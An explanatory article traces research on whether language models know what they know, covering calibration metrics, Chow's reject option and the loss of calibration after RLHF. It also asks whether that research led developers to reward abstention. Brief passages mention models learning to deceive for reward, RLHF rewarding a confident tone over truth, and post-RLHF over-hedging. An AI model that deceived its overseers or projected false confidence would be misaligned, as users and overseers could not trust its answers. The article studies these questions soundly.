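# Did studies of what language models know about their own knowledge lead to training them to abstain?

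## Calibration, abstention and the evidence needed to show influence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. When asked a question, it sometimes presents a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. It can instead abstain by declining to give a specific answer, for example with "I don't know". A model can abstain at the right moments only if something in it tracks how likely its answer is to be right, and researchers have tried to measure whether anything does. Developers have meanwhile reported fewer hallucinations, rewarded models for admitting failure and called for tests that stop rewarding guesses. Whether the research led to the practice is a historical question, and answering it takes some vocabulary, a little arithmetic and a rule for what counts as evidence.

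### How developers build a model, and where confidence comes from

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues any text in a likely way but does not reliably behave as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores typically come from a second model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the check can supply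 the reward. Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. It is used both in training rewards and in tests of finished models.

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Researchers can read it from the model's output probabilities, such as the 0.7 it puts on option B of a multiple-choice question. They can also train a separate predictor on top of the model, or ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which papers often call verbalized confidence. These methods can give different results for the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, measured two forms of self-evaluation. P(True) is the probability the model puts on a particular answer being correct. P(IK),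 for "I know", is the probability that it will answer a question correctly, estimated without reference to any proposed answer. Psychologists, who studied people's confidence long before language models existed, use the broader term metacognition for monitoring one's own knowledge and acting on the result.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. Dawid's standard is that, for every value t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. This is stricter than requiring only that the average forecast match the share of days on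 which it rains. A useless forecaster can still meet this standard perfectly by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

Researchers summarize the mismatch between confidence and accuracy in a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. An ECE of zero is perfect. Figures from two papers are not always comparable, because the ECE depends somewhat on the binning. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, while others divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal widths.

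Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Calibration does not affect the AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance level and 1 for perfect separation.

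A model can have either property without the other, as a small example shows. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer 60% confidence. Model B gives 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. Model C gives 99% to its six right answers and 95% to its four wrong ones.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
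|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | 99% on six right, 95% on four wrong | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

(The ECE here treats each distinct confidence level as one bin.)

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which four answers to discard. Model C is badly overconfident, yet a user who noticed that all its errors have 95% confidence could filter out every one. Relabelling the confidence scale afterwards would correct Model C's overconfidence, but it wouldn't help with Model A because that model's scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

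The last column gives the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the model's confidence and o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Model A's score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. Lower is better, and a model that puts 50% on every true-or-false judgement scores 0.25. Kadavath and colleagues reported the Brier score because it combines calibration with discrimination, which gave conflicting results in some of their tests.

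The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best report is the true probability. If an answer is correct with probability q, the expected score for reporting p works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q. The ECE lacks this property, since Model A gets a perfect ECE by reporting 60% for every question, even if sharper estimates were available. A developer who trained only for low ECE could therefore produce a model that reports the same confidence for everything. The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the loss that pretraining minimises, which is partly why Kalai and colleagues expect base models to be roughly calibrated.

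None of these measures is a hallucination rate. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%. A reported fall in the hallucination rate is also hard to interpret unless the denominator is known, because papers use different ones. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, its errors make up 20% of all questions, 29% of the questions it attempted, and 40% of the questions it did not answer correctly. For long replies, a paper can report the share of claims that are false or the share of replies with at least one false claim, and the second figure is usually much higher.

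### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away L points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for an abstention. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect p points from being right, less (1 − p)L from being wrong. Abstaining brings 0 for certain. So answering pays only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0,

which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

p > L/(1 + L).

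The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. With L = 0 the threshold is 0, so a model should answer if it has any chance of being right. This is binary grading, and it explains the claim that ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. The threshold rises to 50% with L = 1, 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so the penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%. A 99% threshold requires a penalty of 99 points per error.

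Kalai and colleagues use these same four penalties in their experiment, and they also describe an equivalent scheme in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0, and an abstention earns t. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The two versions reward the same choices because they differ only by a shift and a rescaling of the points.

Students meet the rule in exams with negative marking. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, which is the success rate of a blind guess. Guessing at random then gains nothing on average, but ruling out a single option makes a guess worthwhile. Students also see the marking scheme before they start, but language models usually aren't given one. Kalai and colleagues use "open rubric" for a test question that includes the scoring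 for errors and abstentions.

Applying the rule to the three imaginary models shows what abstention requires of a model's confidence. Here are their total scores over the ten questions if each model answers whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −6 | −30 |

Model A can only answer everything or nothing, so its calibration protects it from losses but gains it nothing more. Model B scores a little more by declining the half of the questions on which it is weaker. Model C loses heavily, though with a cut-off at 97% it would score the full 6 points under every penalty. Good abstention therefore needs discrimination first, and then enough calibration to put the cut-off in the right place.

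It does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a machine-learning paper on programs that may decline to classify, makes the point with a threshold of 0.8: whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96 changes nothing, since both call for an answer. A reward with one fixed penalty accordingly teaches a model which side of one line it is on, and no more. Asking for good behaviour at many penalties is a stronger demand. If one spreads the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, pays t for each abstention, and averages the results for a single answer, the score comes to

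(1 + o − (p − o)²)/2,

which contains the Brier term with its sign reversed. A model that abstains well at every threshold is thus a model with good confidence estimates, and a developer can approach the same goal from either end. But the two practices are not interchangeable as historical evidence. A developer who penalises errors at one fixed rate has not thereby adopted a calibration target.

### Chow's reject option

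The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, gave it its standard form in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). His subject was pattern recognition, the kind of work a machine does when it reads printed characters, and his machines had the option to "reject" a doubtful pattern and leave it for a rescan or for a person to inspect. The best policy, Chow showed, is to reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below 1 − t. His t is the complement of the threshold used above, and he tied it to costs:

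t = (cost of a reject − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

If the loss is −1 for a correct answer (a gain of one point), 0 for a reject and L for an error, Chow's t is 1/(1 + L). The machine should then answer when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − t, which equals L/(1 + L).

Later authors usually credit the cost-based reject option to Chow's 1970 paper, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* does. Chow referred readers to his 1957 paper, written while he was at the Burroughs Corporation, on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. There he drew on Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A more recent restatement, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), lets the cost of rejecting vary between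 inputs. This suits questions with unequal stakes. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a wrong load limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

Chow acknowledged that the machine would have read some of the rejected patterns correctly, and that more correct readings are lost per error avoided as errors become rarer. At the margin, his t is the number of errors avoided per extra rejection. With L = 9, t is 0.1, so the last ten rejections remove about one error and nine correct answers. Pushing a language model toward abstention involves the same tradeoff, so a lower hallucination rate is hard to judge without knowing how many correct answers were lost.

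The theory also assumes that a system already has a probability of being right, and covers only how to use it. Chow conceded that in most recognition tasks the designer does not fully know the underlying probabilities and has to work from limited data. The problem is greater for language models, because nothing in decision theory implies that a text predictor's confidence in an answer about, say, a minor politician's birthday is related at all to whether the answer is correct. Studies of models' self-evaluation were designed to measure whether it is.

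### What would count as influence

Developers may have adopted calibration targets, measuring or training for a match between confidence and accuracy. They may have introduced abstention rewards, so that "I don't know" is rewarded more than a wrong answer in training. They may also have changed grading so that tests of finished models penalize errors. Each of these changes could have come from the studies of what models know about their own knowledge. Each could also have come from decision theory in Chow's line, which had an error penalty decades earlier, or from users' complaints about invented facts, which a company could notice without reading any research.

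A study's stated aims do not show that it influenced later training. Kadavath and colleagues hoped that their observations would "lay the groundwork for training more honest models", and since they worked at a company that trains models, the hope was a practical one. But showing influence requires evidence from the point where someone chose a reward or a scoring rule. Such evidence comes in four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest.

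1. Stated reason: a developer, in a published document, cites a study as the reason for a choice in training or grading. A citation in a list of related work does not qualify.
2. Same people: those who did the study also worked on the training or the grading. They certainly knew the findings, though they may have acted for other reasons.
3. Same method: a measure or procedure from the study reappears in the developer's practice, with no citation and no known overlap of staff.
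4. Order in time: the study came first and the practice followed, and nothing else connects them.

The article by Kalai and colleagues shows why it is important to check what each citation supports. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. As sources for the practice of penalising errors, it cites Chow's 1970 paper and a 2021 paper on selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies when a system should decline to answer. It cites Kadavath and colleagues for the separate claims that pretrained models show forms of calibration and that checking answers for consistency can help detect hallucinations. Counting citations alone would therefore credit the model studies with an idea that Kalai and colleagues trace to decision theory. The article also argues for how people should grade models and does not describe how OpenAI trains them.

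Shared methods also need careful interpretation, because some are in general use. A developer who reports a Brier score or subtracts points for errors could have learned to do so from a statistics textbook. Stronger evidence would be a developer labelling each question by how often the model's own sampled answers are right, and then training on those labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did to teach a model to predict P(IK). A developer would be unlikely to arrive at that procedure from user complaints or from Chow's work.

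The grades measure how well the evidence supports a link, not how strong the influence was. Developers publish little about their training. A study may have shaped a reward function through an unrecorded conversation, and someone may have added a citation as a courtesy after the decision. If the only evidence is that a study came before the training, it shows only that influence was possible.

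## The first studies of models' knowledge of their own knowledge, 2020 to 2022

### A chatbot that learned to hedge

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to match a model's wording to its knowledge in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter conversational model from Facebook AI Research that had learned to chat from Reddit discussions and could not look anything up. Human annotators judged whether its replies to 5,000 questions were correct and how sure they sounded. BlenderBot answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. It sounded confident on 29% of them, and only about one in seven of those confident answers was correct.

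The researchers wanted the chatbot to keep answering, with as much confidence as its answers warranted, rather than abstain. Its usual settings also forced replies of at least 20 tokens, which ruled out a bare "I don't know" and produced sentences such as "I'm not sure, but I do know that...".

Their system had two parts. The first, a small neural network called the calibrator, estimated the probability that the chatbot's answer was correct from the chatbot's internal states as it processed the question and its own answer. They trained the calibrator on 50,000 questions, using a program that checked each reply for an accepted answer. The second part was the chatbot itself, fine-tuned to respond to a control token, a marker in the input that sets how confident the wording should be. After the first round of fine-tuning, changing the token often changed the answer as well. In a second round,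 the chatbot also received its original reply and learned to restate it in another tone. When the researchers then forced a confident wording, 88% of the originally correct answers stayed correct, compared with 57% after the first round alone.

If the calibrator put an answer's chance of being correct above 0.375, the chatbot restated the answer confidently, and otherwise it hedged. The researchers chose this threshold to make confident answers correct as often as possible on 1,000 test questions, which they then excluded from the final test. On the remaining questions, the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

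Most of that gain came from the chatbot sounding confident far less often. The researchers counted 1,062 confident replies before the change and 72 after it. At the reported rates, about 145 of the first group and 28 of the second were correct, so the method also eliminated most of the confident replies that were correct. Chow's reject option likewise loses correct answers, but with this method the user can still read the hedged answer.

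It is also doubtful that the calibrator was detecting what the chatbot knew about itself. It rated only 28 answers in the test set as more likely right than wrong. Its expected calibration error was just 0.018, but giving every answer a 5% chance of being right would also have produced almost no error, because about 5% of the answers were right. The researchers also trained a version given only the question, and it did nearly as well. So did BERT, a separate language model that had only the text and not the chatbot's internal states. "Who" and "which" questions were harder for BlenderBot than others, and a separate model can learn that pattern. The researchers accepted that good predictions were possible without the model's internals.

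Their method adjusted each reply as the chatbot produced it. They left for future work the idea of retraining the chatbot to express the right level of confidence. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later cited the paper when describing how it trained Llama 3.

### Calibration as part of honesty

By the end of 2021, people who wanted to build trustworthy assistants were defining what honesty would require of an assistant. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, defined honesty, lies and standards of truthfulness for AI systems. It also proposed ways to judge whether a system's statement is a negligent falsehood, and discussed which institutions might govern AI truthfulness and how developers might build truthful systems.

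Two months later, Anthropic made calibration an explicit aim. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the assistant it hoped to build as helpful, honest and harmless. By their definition, an honest assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also be honest about its own level of knowledge, and they did not think imitating a humble expert's replies was enough. They considered honesty more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers might be able to do more of the training for it without human judges, for example through "calibration training on factual claims".

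Anthropic named calibration as a possible training target in the 2021 paper, before it published the study by Kadavath and colleagues. All 22 people who wrote the 2021 paper are also among the later study's 36 authors. If the company went on to train for calibration, the study may have shown that this was feasible or supplied a method, but the company already had the idea.

### GopherCite and the threshold for "I don't know"

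*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind that can abstain. GopherCite sends a user's question to Google Search and gives the resulting pages to a language model with 280 billion parameters, which writes several candidate answers, each with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. A separate reward model, trained on about 33,000 pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer, scores the candidates. GopherCite returns the candidate with the highest score, or "I don't know" if that score is below a fixed threshold.

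Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite's best versions met both conditions on 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, and on 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the researchers set the threshold so that the system attempted only 70% of the questions, it met both conditions on more than 90% and 80% of those it attempted. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but abstaining improved the results on both sets. The reward model's score worked better as a signal for abstaining than the language model's own probability for its answer.

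Menick and colleagues trained their language model to answer every question. A separate rule then decided when to abstain, and the developer could change how often that happened by moving a threshold. They contrasted this with WebGPT, a similar system from OpenAI, whose training examples included some human-written answers that avoided the question. They described their rule as selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, which places it in the line of work that goes back to Chow. The term describes the rule without stating why they chose it, but it shows that a developer could arrive at "I don't know" without any finding about what language models know of themselves.

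The score was also a poor measure of truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. A threshold on this score removes answers that people would rate as badly supported, but it can let through a false answer backed by a good quotation.

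### Confidence in the model's own words

Mielke and colleagues had added a tone of confidence to the chatbot's answers from outside the model. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) to state its confidence itself. They preferred stated confidence to token probabilities because a model may be sure of a fact and still give a low probability to any one sentence expressing it, since it could phrase the fact in many ways.

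The CalibratedMath test suite uses arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so the model could not become calibrated by copying the confidence of human writers. The suite has 21 kinds of task, from addition and rounding to naming a prime number below a given limit, and divides them further by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written.

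To make the training examples, Lin and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each subdivision, recorded GPT-3's answers and calculated the share that were correct. That share became the target confidence for every question in the subdivision. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the target is 19%, the model's success rate on questions of that type. The researchers acknowledged that such labels are crude. Fine-tuning taught the model to write the percentage after its answer. The researchers kept the answers fixed, so the model could improve its score only by judging them better.

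All the training questions involved addition, subtraction or closely related tasks such as rounding. The researchers then tested whether the skill carried over to different questions, which is known as a test under distribution shift. One test set contained questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on this set, compared with 21% on the training questions. The other set contained multiplication and division problems, which were harder than the training questions. The table compares stated confidence with two ways of reading confidence from the model's probabilities, and with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, set in advance using the training questions. Lower scores are better.

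| Source of confidence | Several correct answers: Brier score | Several correct answers: ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Multiplication and division: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
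| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On the first test set, stated confidence clearly beat the alternatives. Part of its advantage over the token probabilities comes from questions with many correct answers, where a model that could name any of dozens of primes has to divide its probability among them. The result is modest in absolute terms, because stating 50% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.25. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had a Brier score no better than the constant baseline's and the worst calibration of the four. Lin and colleagues called the model "moderately calibrated" under the shift, which is accurate for the first test set but overstates its calibration on the second.

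They also checked whether the model had only learned that questions with big numbers are hard. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 0.297 (lower is better) on the questions with several answers. A version of GPT-3 trained to express its confidence with one of five words instead of a percentage did about as well on these questions (0.290) and much better on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177). The five words were names such as "john" and "sam", which had worked very slightly better than "low", "medium" and "high", so GPT-3 didn't depend on the labels' usual meanings.

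With only 50 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 became nearly as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version, although the researchers calculated its confidence by averaging over its five most likely next tokens. Fifty examples cover very little of the range of question types, and Lin and colleagues took the result as tentative evidence that the model already represented something related to its chance of being right and had only learned from the examples what to report.

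Of the early papers, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) made the most specific proposal about training. Lin, Hilton and Evans used supervised fine-tuning because OpenAI's programming interface made it easier, but they considered reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule more principled. They presented stated confidence as one component of making models honest, and cited *Truthful AI*, which shares an author with their paper, and Askell and colleagues.

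### Multiple-choice questions and the effect of format

Kadavath and colleagues covered far more kinds of question and used four sizes of model, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all their experiments used base models. They began with multiple-choice questions, where confidence is easy to measure. The prompt listed lettered options and ended with the word "Answer:", and they took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option.

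In this format the largest model was well calibrated across all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large public collection of tests, and across MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. It was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA and on a set of logic questions that were hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved again when the prompt included five solved examples. The researchers found no noticeable link within BIG Bench between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration there, so easy questions alone do not explain the result.

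Small changes in format removed much of this calibration. BIG Bench normally lists the options without letters, so the model has to write out the answer, and its calibration was worse in that format. Like Lin and colleagues, the researchers attributed this to the model dividing its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Lettered options remove this ambiguity because each answer has only one label.

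Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt performance more. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 examples did not fix this. Choosing "none of the above" is not quite abstention, since it can be the correct answer, but it does require a model to reject every other option. These models were much better at ranking the options than at judging that none was good enough.

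### Asking the model whether its answer is true

The researchers then showed the model one proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. On answers taken from BIG Bench, the largest model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. This let them measure P(True) on open questions, which come without answer options. They sampled an answer according to the model's own probabilities, put the question and that answer into a new prompt, and took the probability of "(A)" as P(True).

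The researchers applied the procedure to trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short Python programs and passages with the last word missing. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without examples from the task in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated, and the largest model assigned almost all its arithmetic answers a probability above 50%, whether they were right or wrong. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration, and had less effect on how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also noted that a language model usually cannot tell its own text from someone else's, so P(True) is a judgement about a claim in the prompt and involves no special access to how the model produced it.

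Self-evaluation improved again when the prompt included more of the model's own attempts. The researchers sampled five answers to the same question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked the model to evaluate one of them. For a question about the third American president, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice, along with James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington. An answer that recurs is more likely to be right, and the list lets the model use this. The gain was clear on short answers but smaller on programs and worked mathematics, where two good solutions can look quite different.

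Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them. A product developer could have used P(True) to filter out doubtful answers, though this would have required extra computation for every reply.

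### Training a model to predict whether it knows

The researchers had to train the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it will answer a question correctly. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an extra output, called a value head, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label from the question alone. The training used the logarithmic score, so the best prediction in this example is a two-thirds probability of "I know".

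Lin and colleagues gave every question in a group the same target. Here each question had its own target, based on the model's record of answering it, so two questions that look alike could have very different targets. A target can still overstate what the model knows. Owain Evans gave the researchers the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that knew nothing and picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

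The larger models' P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested it on other kinds of task, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and the missing-word passages. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Trained on trivia only: Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier score |
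|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Training on trivia alone carried over to other subjects, but unevenly. In arithmetic, the model separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't better than it had in trivia, but its probabilities were off, which gave it a poor Brier score. On the missing-word passages, it gave nearly everything a low probability and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Training on three more tasks as well as trivia fixed the problems on those three. On school mathematics, this training also made the model better at telling which questions it could answer, but it went from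 underconfident to overconfident. A developer who wanted a model to decline questions below a fixed P(IK) would therefore have needed training data from many subjects, and could not have relied on the same threshold in a new one.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without such information. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), even when they were incorrect, though correct hints raised it more.

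These results leave open whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is, which was also the weak point of the BlenderBot calibrator. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. They trained each model to predict its own P(IK), then looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. On questions that only the first could answer, the first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second's was 0.409. On questions that only the second could answer, the averages were 0.408 and 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

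They also trained each model to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. The second model predicted its own correct answers better than the first model did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both predicted the first model's correct answers equally well. The researchers called these results mixed but encouraging. The results support some self-knowledge in the strict sense, but P(IK) seems to have mostly captured difficulty that the two models shared. This may matter little for abstention, since a model can decline questions it recognises as hard whether or not it is drawing on self-knowledge.

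### Training in experiments, not in products

By the middle of 2022, researchers had trained only experimental copies of models to estimate P(IK) and to state their confidence. The public version of GPT-3 did not start adding percentages to its answers. Kadavath and colleagues had also tried training a model to state P(IK) as a percentage in words, but early experiments brought no major gains, so they used the value head instead and recommended returning to the idea. They wrote that they ultimately wanted models to express calibrated confidence in long replies during ordinary conversation, but they did not propose rewarding abstention or penalizing errors.

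They also warned that their results might not apply to the models people would use. In a brief experiment, they tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF from the same base models, and its confidence was badly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the replies that earn the most reward, which makes it look overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the model's probabilities, largely corrected this on three different tests. This adjustment doesn't change how the options are ranked, so it works only if training has distorted the scale of the confidence but not the order. They cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no such adjustment could correct. OpenAI reported a loss of calibration in GPT-4 the following year.

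They also acknowledged that, because a base model imitates human writing, their tests of what it "knows" could not distinguish the truth from what people generally say. Nor did they address models that learn to deceive in order to earn reward. Such a model's self-evaluation would not be evidence of what it knows, even if it looked honest.

The research groups were in contact. Kadavath and colleagues called the BlenderBot study perhaps the closest to their own and cited the arithmetic study as very recent work. They thanked Owain Evans, Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, a co-author of GopherCite, for comments on a draft. People at three major developers could therefore have learned of the findings without citing them in any later document.

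The connection was even closer at Anthropic, where 30 of the 31 people credited on the company's 2022 paper about training an assistant with RLHF were also credited on the study of self-knowledge. Author lists exaggerate such overlaps, because Anthropic credited most of its technical staff for shared infrastructure, but Saurav Kadavath and Jared Kaplan, who designed and ran most of the self-knowledge experiments, are on both. Yet Anthropic had used the RLHF paper's method to train the assistant whose confidence proved badly miscalibrated, though it started from base models trained on more text. Either that method did not yet include the calibration training that Askell and colleagues had suggested in 2021, or the rest of the process had undone its effect.

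## Loss of calibration after RLHF, and the first case for rewarding "I don't know"

### OpenAI's two plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Both plots use the same subset of MMLU and, as in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues, take the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence. Before post-training, GPT-4's accuracy closely matched its confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074. According to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

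Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, most of GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor came from post-training. Post-training therefore made the model's answers true more often, even though it made its probabilities less reliable.

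The plots cover one model and one format, and leave out open questions, the confidence GPT-4 states in words, and how sure it sounds in conversation. Three of every four options are wrong, and a strong model gives many of them a probability near zero, which probably lowers the average error. OpenAI also compared the model only at the start and end of post-training, so the loss of calibration could have come from fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning, or both. The company withheld the details of its training method.

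### Why a preference reward sharpens probabilities

Suppose a base model gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B 20%, and suppose these figures are accurate. Pretraining gives the model a reason to keep them, because the logarithmic score is proper. Reinforcement learning doesn't. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model says A with probability x, its expected reward is

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.6x,

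which is highest at x = 1. A model that always says A is doing what most users want. But anyone who reads its output probability as confidence will now see 100% where the true figure is 80%.

RLHF rarely goes that far, since developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best achievable distribution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

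In the example, the expected rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds on A by e³, or about 20. This raises the odds from 4:1 to about 80:1, and the probability of A from 80% to almost 99%.

This formula also helps distinguish lost calibration from lost information. If the reward gap between two answers is proportional to the base model's log-odds, training raises all the old probabilities to the same power. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so raising it again restores the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their assistant's calibration this way, so it seems to have been close to this case. If the reward also depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as style, the distortion differs from question to question and no single temperature can undo it. Right and wrong answers that once had different probabilities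 may then end up with the same one. OpenAI's plots don't show which of these happened to GPT-4. Its steady exam scores show that it still picked the best option about as often, but not whether its confidence still distinguished the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

Wording is a separate problem from output probabilities. A rater who cannot check a fact may choose the reply that sounds surer, and the reward model then learns to reward a confident tone. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, later described RLHF in general as a series of proxies for what developers really want, and training can drift further from that aim at every step (*Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, 2023). Here the raters' approval is a proxy for truth, and the reward model's score is a proxy for their approval.

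However, OpenAI listed "excessively hedging" among the faults a model may show after RLHF, and blamed such faults partly on vague instructions to the people who label the data. Depending on their instructions, these labelers could presumably produce a model that hedges too much or too little.

### Asking the model for a number

If training has distorted a model's output probabilities, a user can still ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five assistants: ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. The researchers did not train any of the assistants to state their confidence.

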